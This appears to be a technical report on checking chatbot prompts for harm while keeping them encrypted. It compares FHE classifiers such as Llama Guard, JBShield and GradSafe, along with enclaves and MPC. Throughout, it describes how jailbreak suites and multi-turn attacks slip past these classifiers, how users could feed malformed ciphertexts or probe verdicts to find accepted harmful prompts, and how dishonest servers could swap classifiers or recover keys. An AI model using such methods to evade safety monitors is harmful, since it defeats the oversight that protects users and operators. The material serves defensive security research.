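| AutoDAN | 100 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| DrAttack | 100 | 11.0 | 7.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| MultiJail | 315 | 9.5 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| ActorAttack | 600 | 16.3 | 16.2 | 16.3 | 16.2 |
| Average | | 11.0 | 7.1 | 11.0 | 10.8 |

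The average counts every test set equally. If it counted every attack equally, Llama Guard would reduce the rate by less, from about 13% to 10%.

JBShield blocked 23% of attacks on average, but only ones that the chatbot would have refused anyway, so it did not reduce the number of harmful answers. Similarly, GradSafe blocked 58 of 100 DrAttack attacks but none of the 11 that worked. If it had blocked 58 at random, the chance of missing all 11 would have been less than one in ten thousand. This is probably because both classifiers read the chatbot's internal state, so they also miss prompts that the chatbot fails to recognise as harmful. Llama Guard is a separate model and makes different mistakes.

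*JBShield* (2025), which introduced the method, reported much better results, with high accuracy on five language models, even for 100 jailbreaks that had worked on all five. Encryption can't explain the gap, given the 99.7% agreement. The choice of sample prompts or Min and colleagues' decision to read only the final layer might explain it, but nobody has tested this.

ActorAttack spreads a harmful request over several messages, and all three classifiers let through 98.5% to 99.8% of its sessions. Llama Guard prevented one harmful answer in 600 sessions. Classifying unencrypted text doesn't solve this problem. Wang and colleagues found that another multi-turn attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against nearly every guardrail they tested, including those that check the answers as well as the prompts.

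Better classifiers exist for single prompts. On the same six test sets, with the same chatbot but a different judge, Wang and colleagues' figures average 10.0% with no classifier and 9.1% with the original Llama Guard. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning first, reduced the average to 4.2%, but that reasoning would take far too long under encryption, where each token takes a minute or more on most systems. WildGuard reached 5.0% without such reasoning, so it looks like a better candidate for encryption than Llama Guard. However, it rejected more than 10% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, which are designed to look suspicious.

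By comparison, encrypted Llama Guard wrongly refused 22 of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts and 11 of 805 ordinary requests, or 1.8% overall. GradSafe wrongly refused three of the 1,805 prompts and JBShield one, which is unsurprising because both block so little.

Wang and colleagues also found that checking the answer along with the prompt reduces false refusals. WildGuard's false refusal rate on OR-Bench fell below 5% when it checked both. Min and colleagues left out answer checking because it can start only after the chatbot has finished, which would lengthen the already long wait in an encrypted system.

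### Where the zero added latency comes from

Min and colleagues report that none of the three classifiers delays the answer. They measured this with the chatbot on one H200 GPU, the classifier on another, and answers of 200 tokens. Generating 200 tokens takes so long that the verdict is always ready first. They give no absolute times, so the result doesn't show how long a user waits.

Other systems give a rough idea of how long a check would take. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automatically divides encrypted computations among GPUs. The software processed a prompt with 128 encrypted tokens through Llama-3-8B in 94.5 seconds on one H100 and in 25.3 seconds on eight. A 2,048-token prompt is 16 times as long, so checking it on one H100 would take at least 25 minutes.

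Generating the answer takes far longer. *Cachemir* needs just under 100 seconds per token for the same model, or about five and a half hours for 200 tokens. ROSETTA, which combines CKKS with TFHE, needs between 1.3 and 6.8 minutes per token, depending on the model and the length of the text. A 25-minute check adds little to a wait that long.

The check still uses a second GPU, or half the first one's capacity. A company could instead use that hardware to run a second chatbot and serve more users.

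Streaming, in which the user sees each token as soon as it is ready, would change the comparison. The server needs the gate to compute the first *Z*, so it can't send anything until the verdict is ready. Llama Guard should cause little delay, because it processes the prompt at the same time as the chatbot. JBShield needs only a few more steps after the prompt is processed. GradSafe would delay the first tokens much longer, since a backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward pass.

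Streaming could also reveal the verdict. The server can't see where an answer ends, so it always produces 200 tokens, but a refusal ends after about ten. If the user's software disconnected at that point, as ordinary chat software would, the company could guess that the answer was a refusal. To prevent this, the software would have to keep receiving tokens until the server finished. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* describes a system that avoids this problem by fixing the number of tokens in advance and delivering them all at the end, though a user might wait hours for a refusal.

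### What a security team loses

After a filter blocks a prompt, a security team still has work to do. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts belonging to two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, and that the Iranian operators invented seven journalists whose names appeared on nearly 100 articles. Both groups connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location.

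Most requests from the operators of the Russian and Iranian influence campaigns would have looked harmless to a classifier. The Iranian operators asked ChatGPT to improve long articles and write pitches to editors. The Russian operators mostly used it to write reports to their superiors that described the campaigns in detail, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that this shortcut "helped get them caught". OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* has a section on internal reporting for each campaign.

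With encrypted prompts, OpenAI could not have read the reports, but it would have had the accounts' network addresses and payment details, and the times and sizes of their requests. It might have noticed the VPNs, but many honest people use those too.

Readable prompts also help investigators find connections. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts promoting a supposed expert institute in Israel, whose website was largely copied academic work. The operators had told ChatGPT to remove any sign that they were Russian. One of them had also asked for logos for a dozen Telegram channels and repeatedly requested summaries, in Russian, of the channels' activity. These requests connected the channels to the accounts that promoted the institute.

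Groups also come back after a ban. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a repeat offender, probably from Russia, that used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video generators. A company that can't compare new requests with old ones would find it much harder to recognise such a group.

Ordinary moderation also becomes harder. A company can't suspend someone for repeated harmful requests if it doesn't know they made any. An attacker can try hundreds of variations of a jailbreak and learn from each refusal, while the company sees only that a customer is sending many requests. Min and colleagues acknowledge that operators of ordinary chatbots can fall back on reading conversations or having human moderators do so, and that encryption makes this impossible.

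A user who sees a refusal can appeal by showing the company the prompt. The company can then run the unencrypted version of the classifier on it and will nearly always get the same verdict. But the company has to rely on complaints to find wrong refusals, so if the classifier often refused harmless questions in one language, the company might not notice for months.

Missed attacks are harder to learn from, because only the attacker knows that a jailbreak succeeded and has little reason to report it. A company usually improves a classifier by collecting missed attacks from live traffic and adding them to the training data. With encrypted prompts, it would have to rely on published test sets, hired testers and volunteers, and it wouldn't know how well the classifier works on real users' prompts.

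### Limits that apply to everyone

A company that can't single out bad users can restrict all of them. It can cap daily requests, ask for identification when someone opens an account, or offer only a model that lacks dangerous knowledge or abilities. With a cap of 50 requests a day, an attacker who needs 1,000 attempts to find a working jailbreak would take 20 days with one account. The same cap would apply to honest users, though most would rarely reach it.

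The server could also, in effect, ban users who are refused too often, without anyone at the company knowing who was banned. It would keep an encrypted count of each user's refusals by adding 1 − *g* after every request. A second encrypted comparison would check whether the count had passed a limit, and if so, the gate would close for all later requests. Min and colleagues don't propose this, but it needs only operations that their system already uses.

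Such a counter would have to allow for mistakes. Llama Guard wrongly refused 1.4% of ordinary requests in the tests, so a limit of three refusals would lock out a typical honest user after about 220 requests. A limit such as ten refusals in the last 100 requests would be less likely to lock out honest users. The count would also have to be tied to the account, because otherwise a user could reset it by creating a new secret key. An innocent user who was locked out would have to contact the company for help.

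### Releasing one bit or a count

Another option is to reveal only the verdict, for example by having several independent parties decrypt it jointly. The company would learn a single bit per prompt, "safe" or "harmful", and could then warn the user or suspend the account.

A one-bit flag is poor evidence that a prompt is harmful, because harmful prompts are rare. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is harmful and a service receives a million a day. At the average rates in the tests, Llama Guard would flag about 610 of the 1,000 harmful prompts and about 13,700 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 23 would be correct. Moderators normally check flagged prompts by reading them, but they can't read encrypted ones. The company could ask flagged users to disclose their prompts, but guilty users would refuse, as would many innocent users with something private to protect.

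A count of flags for each account is more informative and reveals less about any one prompt. An ordinary user would have one or two flags per 100 requests, so random errors would be very unlikely to produce 20. But a classifier tends to repeat its mistakes on the same kind of text, so the flags could still come from a nurse who asks about overdoses or a novelist who writes about murder. A high count might therefore justify a conversation with the user or a lower daily limit, but hardly a permanent ban.

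The company could also publish or review the total number of flagged prompts across all users. This would show whether attacks were increasing and whether a new version of the classifier flagged more prompts than the old one, without identifying any user. The server could add up the verdicts directly only if they were all encrypted under the same key.

Decrypting a verdict can also expose the secret key, because a known attack on approximate schemes such as CKKS recovers it from decrypted results. The system in *Static Bootstrap Placement* avoids this attack because the user never sends a decrypted result back to the server. A monitor that releases verdicts loses that protection, so whoever decrypts them must round the result to yes or no, or add enough noise to hide the encryption error.

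None of this would have done much against the influence campaigns. A request to polish an article or summarise a Telegram channel would usually get the verdict "safe", so the operators' counts would have stayed near zero. Catching them under encryption would require a classifier that examines many conversations together. Min and colleagues list handling even a single encrypted conversation history as future work.

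## What the encryption guarantee leaves open to a dishonest server or user

The systems described so far mostly assume that the server runs the agreed program and the user follows the encryption protocol. The formal guarantee behind FHE is also limited to attackers who see only ciphertexts. With a safety monitor, however, someone decrypts the verdicts, the server could run a different program, and some users want to defeat the check.

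### What the guarantee promises

Cryptographers define the guarantee as a game called IND-CPA, short for indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack. Li and Micciancio (2021), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, give the version for FHE:

1. A referee creates the keys and gives the attacker the public key and the evaluation keys, but not the secret key.
2. The attacker chooses two messages, *x*₀ and *x*₁.
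3. The referee encrypts one of them and hands over the ciphertext.
4. The attacker guesses which message it contains.

The scheme is secure if, for every attacker with realistic computing power, the difference

|Pr(guess *x*₁ when it contains *x*₀) − Pr(guess *x*₁ when it contains *x*₁)|

is negligible. The two messages could be a request for a cake recipe and a request for a nerve agent, as long as both fill the same number of ciphertexts. Running a classifier on the ciphertext doesn't help the attacker, because that takes only the evaluation keys, which the attacker already has.

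*Attacks Against the IND-CPAD Security of Exact FHE Schemes*, by Cheon, Choe and colleagues, explains that the encryption guarantee is enough when only the decryption key's owner and the person who encrypted the data have access to it. This covers a user who decrypts a chatbot's answer and tells nobody, but not a company that passes a classifier's verdicts to other people.

### Decrypted results can expose the key

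In the toy cipher, the ciphertext (123, 165) decrypts to 304 before rounding. BFV would round this to 3, but CKKS returns all of 304, including the error. Anyone who has both the ciphertext and the 304 can work out the secret key *s*. They get 123*s* = 165 − 304 = −139, which wraps around to 861, so *s* = 7.

Li and Micciancio tested the main open-source CKKS libraries on typical computations, such as averages, variances and the logistic function, and recovered the secret key within seconds. The attack required only the inputs, the ciphertexts and the decrypted results. The libraries had implemented CKKS correctly, and CKKS does satisfy IND-CPA, but that definition doesn't cover attackers who see decrypted results.

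In one example, several hospitals encrypt patient records under one key, and an investigator receives a seemingly harmless statistic computed from them. The statistic could be enough to recover the key and decrypt every hospital's records. OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure* describes a similar risk for companies that pool encrypted data to train a model.

A bank that uses an outside vendor to monitor prompts could make the same mistake. The vendor keeps the encrypted verdicts it computes, so if the bank sends back decrypted scores to help adjust the threshold, the vendor has both the ciphertexts and the scores they decrypt to. One score in one slot reveals less than a whole decrypted ciphertext, but IND-CPA doesn't establish how many scores the bank can safely share. Li and Micciancio show that a scheme can be secure for any chosen number of decryptions and completely insecure after one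 more.

They proposed a stronger definition, IND-CPA-D, in which the attacker also chooses the computations and sees decrypted results, provided that the attacker could already calculate the correct answers. The stronger definition adds nothing for a scheme that always decrypts exactly, so they concluded that exact schemes such as BFV and TFHE were safe.

Cheon and colleagues showed that exact schemes such as BFV and TFHE can also leak information about the key in practice, because they occasionally decrypt wrongly. A wrong answer reveals that the error in a ciphertext exceeded a known limit, and that limit being crossed gives information about the key. Developers of BFV software often assume that the errors in different ciphertexts are independent and partly cancel out. Errors in copies of the same ciphertext add up instead, so an attacker who chooses the computation can force a failure.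 This attack broke the default BFV settings in the OpenFHE library. TFHE was harder to attack. At its default failure rate of about 2⁻⁴⁰, producing a single failure would have taken about 300 years on one processor thread, although 256 simulated failures were enough to recover the whole key.

### Noise, rounding and fixed applications

*Drifting Towards Better Error Probabilities in Fully Homomorphic Encryption Schemes*, by Bernard, Joye and colleagues, fixes TFHE's failure-rate problem by changing one step of bootstrapping. With this change, settings designed for a failure rate of 2⁻⁶⁴ reach 2⁻¹²⁸ with no noticeable slowdown. According to Zama's *Security and cryptography*, 2⁻¹²⁸ is now the default limit in its TFHE software.

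For CKKS, the standard defence is to add random noise to a decrypted result before sharing it. Li, Micciancio and colleagues (2022) proved in *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy* that this works if the noise is large enough to hide the original error. They put the necessary amount at about 75 bits, or about 45 if the designer accepts a statistical risk of 2⁻⁶⁴. Substantially less noise leaves CKKS open to attack.

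In a large classifier, that much noise would hide the score completely. The most precise CKKS refresh described earlier leaves about 28 bits of precision, and the noise would be 45 bits larger than the error. The designer would have to calculate with far more precision, which requires a larger modulus and makes every operation slower.

The noise also has to grow with the number of results that people share. Lee, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games*, used proof-checking software to verify that an attacker's probability of winning the IND-CPA-D game is at most

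*β* + √(*qn*) / (2*γ*),

where *β* is the limit for the ordinary game, *q* is the number of shared results, *n* is the number of values in each, and *γ* is the width of the noise relative to the error. A million results therefore need noise 1,000 times as wide as one result does, which costs about 10 more bits. A simpler analysis would demand noise a million times as wide, or 20 more bits. The checked proof doesn't yet cover a specific CKKS program.

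Rounding loses less useful information when the result is a yes/no verdict. The bank can convert the score to yes or no before sharing it, which discards the digits that contain the error. *Practical q-IND-CPA-D-Secure Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* (Nürnberger, 2024) proposes a version of CKKS that rounds off the affected digits itself. A verdict can still reveal something about the error if the score is so close to the threshold that the error decides the outcome, but this should be rare.

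Designers can also reduce the noise by planning for one application. Making the scheme safe for every possible computation would mean allowing for the largest error any computation could cause, which makes the parameters impractically large. Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues, in *Application-Aware Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, recommend first fixing the functions the server may run and the range of the inputs, then setting the noise for those alone. They argue that some published attacks succeed only because the attacker sets the parameters for one computation and runs another.

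This approach suits a monitor, which runs the same classifier all day, but it protects the key only if the server actually runs that classifier.

### Changing what the classifier looks for

Suppose a company promises to check encrypted prompts for weapons advice, but later, under government pressure, replaces the classifier's weights with those of a model that detects political opinions. The server still receives an encrypted prompt and returns an encrypted 0 or 1, and the key holder cannot tell from the ciphertext that a 1 now indicates a political opinion.

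The harm depends on who can read the verdict. If only the user can, the company could refuse political questions but wouldn't learn anyone's opinions, and users would probably notice the odd refusals. If the company or a regulator receives the verdicts, the recipient would get a list of people with certain political views. Independent holders of key shares might help compile this list while believing they were decrypting weapons alerts.

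Belfort acknowledges that the server running its encrypted language model could run a different model and return the result as a valid ciphertext, and that users get no proof that it didn't. Ordinary cloud services don't offer such a proof either. A dishonest server could also skip the classifier and return an encryption of the word "safe" to save GPU time.

The key holder can catch crude cheating by mixing in test prompts with known answers. Because the prompts are encrypted, the server can't tell the tests from real prompts, so it can't behave well only on the tests. But if the tests include only recipes and questions about bombs, they won't reveal a classifier that flags politics as well as bombs.

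### Learning the key from one-bit reactions

A dishonest server can also attack the secret key. *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity* (Bian, Choe and colleagues, 2026) studies a client that checks whether each decrypted result is in a plausible range and asks for a new one if it isn't. The server returns ciphertexts designed to decrypt to a value in or out of range depending on one small part of the key. It sees only whether the client accepts each result, not the decrypted numbers.

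This was enough to recover the whole key in every test. For an ordinary key with a ring dimension of 65,536, the attack took about 109,000 reactions and, in the standard setting, 142 minutes on one processor thread. It took far fewer reactions for keys that are mostly zeros, such as 1,801 for a key with 128 non-zero entries.

A careful bank might create this opening by resending prompts that get absurd scores. An absurd score is a sign that the classifier's polynomials failed on the prompt, so the bank has good reason to reject the score. But when the bank resends the prompt, the vendor learns that the result was out of range. A bank whose employees send 10,000 prompts a day under one key would provide 109,000 reactions within 11 days.

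Added noise doesn't prevent this attack. The server's out-of-range values are four times the permitted limit, and noise large enough to disguise them would also make the bank reject honest results. Bian and colleagues recommend that the client respond the same way whether or not a result passes its check. The bank could, for example, block the prompt at its own gateway and never ask the vendor to repeat the calculation. If it can't avoid a visible reaction, it can limit the number of rejections per key and investigate any sudden rise.

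### Proving that the right program ran

Verifiable FHE addresses a dishonest server more directly by requiring it to send, with the encrypted verdict, a short proof that it applied an agreed program to the ciphertexts it received. The key holder rejects any verdict without a valid proof, so the server can no longer substitute another classifier or a specially made ciphertext.

Such proofs take a lot of computation. *Lasagne* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes 6 to 12 minutes on one processor core to produce a 30-megabyte proof for a program with about a million additions and multiplications arranged in 16 layers. The paper reports 2.27 hours for an earlier system, Phalanx, and 9.26 hours for another, Blind Fractal. If the program applies the same steps to 16 packed values at once, *Lasagne* takes 4 to 5 minutes.

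Llama Guard performs roughly two trillion operations on 128 tokens, about two million times as many. If proving time grew in proportion, a proof would take more than 20 years on one core. *Lasagne* works with BFV and the related scheme BGV, but not with CKKS, which encrypted transformers mostly use. Bian and colleagues mention recent proof systems for CKKS but say the extra computation makes them hard to use in practice.

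Researchers have made more progress on parts of the problem. *Practical SNARGs for Matrix Multiplications over Encrypted Data* describes proofs of 183 to 250 kilobytes for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a transformer's arithmetic. For large enough matrices, a client can check the proof faster than it could do the multiplication itself. Peshawaria, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Laminate* that making verification faster than local computation remains a challenge in general. Bootstrapping is harder to prove. Deo and Tremblay Thibault (2026) produced smaller proofs for TFHE's bootstrapping than earlier systems did, but their proofs took much longer to create and check.

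Proofs are feasible for small classifiers. A network the size of Google's fraud detector, with about 19,000 weights, performs about 40,000 operations, far fewer than the program in the *Lasagne* test. Someone would have to convert it to whole-number arithmetic for BFV, but a proof should then take minutes at most. That is too slow for live filtering but fast enough for checking a sample of verdicts overnight.

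Even a perfect proof shows only that the server ran a particular set of weights. Someone the key holder trusts has to test that those weights detect weapons advice and not political opinions. The server must then publicly commit to the tested weights, for instance by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of them, so that every later proof refers to the same weights.

### Ciphertexts that no honest user would make

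A user can also attack the monitor, most simply by sending it a different prompt from the one the chatbot receives. Min and colleagues let users submit any prompt but assume that they encrypt it correctly. A dishonest user could replace the single 1 in a token's one-hot vector with 0.5 in two places, which would give the model an embedding halfway between two words. No real text produces such an input, and nobody has tested how the classifiers respond to it.

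This would also make attacks easier to find, because an attacker can adjust mixtures of words much more finely than whole words. The server could check under encryption that each entry *y* satisfies *y*² = *y*, which is true only of 0 and 1, and that each list adds up to 1. It could then build the result into the gate, which would require extra levels and another encrypted comparison.

Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a ciphertext has the right form, but the user still chooses the random numbers used to encrypt it. Bernard and colleagues point out that the usual definition of IND-CPA-D doesn't cover this choice, because it applies only when the encryption software draws the numbers honestly. A user who deliberately picks bad ones may make decryption failures more likely. This does little harm if each user has a separate key, since they would only spoil their own results. It is more dangerous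 when many users encrypt under one joint key, because a failure that reveals part of the key endangers everyone's prompts. Bernard and colleagues therefore define a stronger version of IND-CPA-D in which the attacker may choose the random numbers.

### Learning the classifier from its answers

FHE hides the user's data from the server, but it doesn't automatically hide the server's program from a user with the secret key. Suppose a user of the toy cipher encrypts 0 with an error of 4, and the server multiplies the ciphertext by a secret weight of 2. The result is still 0, which by itself reveals nothing about the weight, but the multiplication doubles the error. The raw decryption is therefore 8, and the user can divide it by 4 to get the weight.

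A scheme has *circuit privacy*, also called function privacy, if the returned ciphertext reveals nothing about the computation except its result. Alexandru and colleagues note that neither IND-CPA nor IND-CPA-D includes this property, and that the common schemes achieve it only through computationally demanding steps, such as adding a very large amount of noise or bootstrapping the result. A security vendor needs circuit privacy if it uses FHE partly to keep a proprietary classifier secret from its customers, but Llama Guard doesn't need it for its weights because Meta has published them.

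Circuit privacy doesn't hide the answers, and a user can learn a lot about the classifier from them. For a linear classifier with 768 weights and a constant, 769 exact scores are enough to work out all the numbers. A yes/no verdict contains at most one bit, so if each of the 769 numbers has 16 bits, an attacker would need at least 12,304 verdicts to recover them all, and probably many more.

Attackers usually need only one harmful prompt that the classifier accepts, not a copy of the whole classifier. If they receive a score, they can see whether each change of wording brings the prompt closer to the threshold. If they receive only a yes/no verdict, they learn nothing from a change until the prompt crosses the threshold. They can still find such a prompt by trial and error, but it takes more attempts.

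An encrypted yes/no verdict can unintentionally reveal a score. If the gate outputs 0.8 instead of 1 for a borderline prompt, a user who examines the decrypted numbers could see how narrowly the prompt passed. The noise that Min and colleagues add to hide blocked answers also makes this harder to see, but a comparison that produces values closer to 0 or 1 would be a better solution.

### What the traffic reveals

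Belfort states that encryption hides the content of a request but not the fact that someone made it. The server still sees the time, network address and size of each request. An observer can therefore learn something from a burst of encrypted prompts sent from a law firm's address the night before a merger announcement, even without reading them.

The server can estimate a prompt's length fairly well from the size of the encrypted prompt. If each ciphertext has room for the embeddings of eight tokens, a prompt that needs five ciphertexts has 33 to 40 tokens. The user's device can hide the length by padding every prompt to the same size, but the server then has to process the padding too. Padding a 40-token prompt to 128 tokens more than triples the work.

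The timing of requests can reveal a verdict that only the user's device has decrypted. Users often reword a refused request and try again straight away. If the same user sends two requests of similar length within a minute, the server's operator could guess that the classifier blocked the first. One such guess is unreliable, but a long record of quick retries would suggest which users the classifier often blocks.

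An anonymising network can hide the user's address, but it can't hide that several requests come from the same person. To process a prompt, the server has to load the evaluation keys that match that user's secret key. The keys therefore act as a permanent pseudonym, and if the user pays by card or logs in even once, the provider can attach a name to it. Creating new keys for every session would break the link, but a system like Bel-0 would require uploading another 45 gigabytes each time. A bank that encrypts everything under one key hides its employees better, because the vendor sees only the bank's evaluation keys and the address of its gateway.

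## Hardware enclaves, on-device filters and multi-party protocols compared

A company can check prompts without FHE and still keep its staff from reading them. It can run the classifier inside isolated hardware or on the user's own device, or divide the calculation between computers that each see only part of the data.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the operating system and the machine's administrators. The processor also encrypts the enclave's memory. The prompt is plaintext inside the enclave, so an ordinary classifier such as Llama Guard can run unchanged.

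The user's device first has to confirm that it is talking to a real enclave running the right program, a check called *remote attestation*.

1. The server's hardware produces a report containing a fingerprint of the software in the enclave, and signs it with a key that the chip's maker vouches for.
2. The user's device verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects.
3. The device and the enclave agree on a fresh key, and the device encrypts the prompt with it.
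4. The enclave decrypts the prompt, runs the classifier and sends out only what its program allows, such as an encrypted answer for the user and a verdict for the company.

jer and extro (2026), in *confidential processing*, describe the checks for a journal app whose AI model can run in Microsoft's cloud. The app verifies AMD's signature on the processor's report, a signed record of what the machine booted, and separate evidence from the Nvidia GPU. It also rejects processors with outdated firmware. The expected values are part of the open-source app, so the company can't change them without visibly releasing a new version. If any check fails, the app sends nothing.

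The fourth step gives a monitor much more freedom than FHE does, because the designer chooses who learns the verdict. The company could receive only an alert's category and severity, as OpenAI does in Private Safety Processing, and suspend an account on that basis. The chatbot and the classifier can read the same decrypted prompt, which solves the binding problem. Attestation also shows which classifier ran, whereas FHE needs a separate, very slow proof.

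Enclaves are fast as well. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025) tested a chat protocol on an Nvidia H100 in confidential mode and called the added delay negligible for a large enough model, such as Qwen-32B. Much of the extra work is encrypting data moving between the CPU and the GPU, and a prompt is only a few kilobytes. A small classifier might slow down by a larger percentage because it does less computing per prompt, but by far less than under FHE.

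Several companies already sell or test such services. Brave's *Verifiable Privacy and Transparency* describes how it began running models for Leo, its AI assistant, in enclaves operated by NEAR AI on Nvidia GPUs. The attestation report includes fingerprints of the model and the code that runs it. *Brave adds end-to-end encryption for Leo AI chats* (Sudhanshu K, 2026) reports that since October the browser has encrypted conversations with GLM 5.3 Flash, one of Leo's models, on the user's device, so that even Brave can't read them. The browser sends them through Oblivious HTTP, a relay system that hides the user's network address from the server.

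WhatsApp and Google have similar systems, according to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, which also estimated about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch one by mid-2027. OpenAI began piloting one with a small group of business customers on 25 November, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026).

### How enclaves fail

Attestation shows which software is running, but that software may still have flaws. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two attacks that became public in November 2026. At Phala, which runs models only in enclaves, the breached server was in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. The attacker had also broken into a monitoring dashboard outside the enclave. OpenRouter, a service that had sent Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, stopped sending it any.

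At NEAR AI, the hardware worked as intended, but the program inside the enclave had a control route that could run code sent to it without a password. A bug in NEAR's proxy let an outside request through, and an attacker ran malicious code between 6 and 8 November. Volunteer auditors had noted the missing password in August but not the two flaws that made it dangerous. Brave's first enclave service ran on NEAR AI's machines, but that alone doesn't show that the attacker reached any conversations with Leo, Brave's assistant.

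A third case is Venice, which resells access to enclave-based models. The user's prompt is encrypted on its way to the enclave, but that encryption doesn't cover the key used to encrypt the answer, and Venice's server rewrites this key on every request. An insider could substitute their own key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, had missed this flaw. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services.

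Physical attacks don't depend on such mistakes. In autumn 2025, university teams showed that a small circuit board placed between a server's memory and its processor could defeat enclaves. One attack, Battering RAM, used about $50 of parts on older DDR4 memory. Another, TEE.fail, worked on newer DDR5 memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. It recovered secret keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD machines, including, in some cases, the keys that sign attestation reports. An operator with such a key can run software on an unprotected machine and sign a false report that the software is running in an enclave.

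Intel and AMD don't design their enclaves to protect against attacks by someone with physical access. This matters a great deal for a private monitor, because the company running the servers, or its cloud provider, has the easiest physical access to them. Portnoy and Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, doubt that enclaves reconcile AI with end-to-end encrypted messaging, as the title of *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (2026) shows.

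### Filters on the user's device

The simplest way to hide a prompt from a monitor's staff is to classify it on the user's device. An app downloads the classifier, scores each prompt, and either sends it to the chatbot or refuses. The user has to trust the app not to report the text, and the company has to trust the device to run the filter.

OpenAI's Privacy Filter, released in April 2026, comes close to this. OpenAI describes it as a small open-weight model that finds and masks personal details in text. Windows Report's *OpenAI Launches Privacy Filter, a New Model That Auto-Redacts Sensitive Data* notes that it can run locally and accepts up to 128,000 tokens, a thousand times as many as Bel-0. But it detects personal data, not harmful requests, and the people who install it want it to work.

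A user who wants weapons advice can delete an on-device filter, change it to always return "safe", or use its weights to calculate which changes of wording lower the score fastest. They can also test thousands of versions of a prompt without the company seeing any of them. With FHE, the classifier stays on the server, so a user can learn about it only from its answers. Local filters are therefore best on devices the user doesn't control, such as a bank's laptops, or for catching honest mistakes before confidential text leaves the organization.

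A local filter has no encryption overhead, but the device limits its size. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard take up 16 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format and about 4 gigabytes when compressed to 4 bits. jer and extro would prefer all their customers to run the journal's model at home, but they offer the cloud version because some computers are too old. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes the same choice between running a weaker model locally and letting a server read the prompt, and proposes a protocol for sending the work to a server privately.

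### Splitting the computation

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets several computers calculate with data that none of them can read alone. The user's device splits each number into random-looking shares, as in the split-key example. With arithmetic that wraps around at 1,000, the device could hide a 5 by sending 812 to one server and 193 to another. To multiply by a known weight of 3, each server triples its own share. The results, 436 and 579, add up to 1,015, which wraps around to 15.

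Multiplying two hidden numbers *x* and *y* takes communication. The servers prepare shares of two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and of their product *c*. They then reveal α = *x* − *a* and β = *y* − *b* to each other and use

*xy* = *c* + α*b* + β*a* + αβ.

If *x* = 5, *y* = 4, *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, then α is 3, β is 1, and the formula gives 6 + 9 + 2 + 3 = 20. The differences α and β reveal nothing about *x* and *y* because *a* and *b* are random and secret. Each successive multiplication needs another round of messages, so a deep network needs many rounds. The servers can send the verdict to anyone they agree on, but they can also read the prompt if they pool their shares.

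The user's device can take the place of one server, which removes the risk of two servers colluding. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *EncFormer*, combine this arrangement with FHE:

1. The device encrypts the prompt with CKKS and keeps the secret key.
2. The server does the matrix multiplications on the ciphertexts.
3. Before each function that CKKS handles badly, such as softmax, the server adds a secret random mask and sends the ciphertexts to the device. The device decrypts them and sees only masked numbers. Those numbers and the server's mask are now two shares of the data.
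4. The device and the server compute the function together with MPC.
5. The device encrypts its share of the result and returns it, and the server adds its own share. The new ciphertext has its full set of levels, so the server never has to bootstrap.

Zhu and colleagues ran BERT-Base on one A100 GPU using a combination of FHE and MPC. Processing 128 tokens took 2.1 minutes over a fast local network and 8.9 minutes over a 100-megabit connection with an 80-millisecond round trip. They measured the computation time and calculated the network delays from the number and size of the messages. The MPC steps exchanged 2.2 gigabytes, and the conversions between FHE and MPC added about a tenth more. Without protection, the same GPU needs 4.5 milliseconds, so the protected version is roughly 30,000 times slower even on the local network.

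EncFormer was 3.5 times as fast as THOR and 1.9 times as fast as Powerformer over the local network when all three used the same FHE software. Its advantage over newer FHE systems is less clear, since MOAI takes about as long for the same model on a newer GPU, and Tricycle takes less time, with no messages during the calculation. Hybrids do better on small models. In the system by Biswas and colleagues, where the device computes the activation functions on plaintext, a GPU server classified a small image in 13.65 seconds over a 10-megabit connection.

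In EncFormer only the user learns the result, so a company could not read the verdict, as with FHE. A modified protocol could send the result to the server instead, but the user's device would still take part in every layer. The security proof assumes that the device follows the protocol, and a hostile user could falsify its shares, just as they could falsify the intermediate values in the system by Biswas and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues leave protection against cheating to future work.

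### Fast methods that make a different security claim

Some products offer "encrypted" AI with almost no slowdown. *Encrypted Large Model Inference* (Buban, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Equivariant Encryption, a method from the company Nesa that scrambles a model's data so that the user's device can unscramble the result after the server computes on it. For example, suppose the server needs to apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to (3, −1, 2). The device shuffles the numbers into (−1, 2, 3), the server returns (0, 2, 3), and the device unshuffles this into the correct answer, (3, 0, 2). The server does about as much arithmetic as usual and needs no polynomial approximations.

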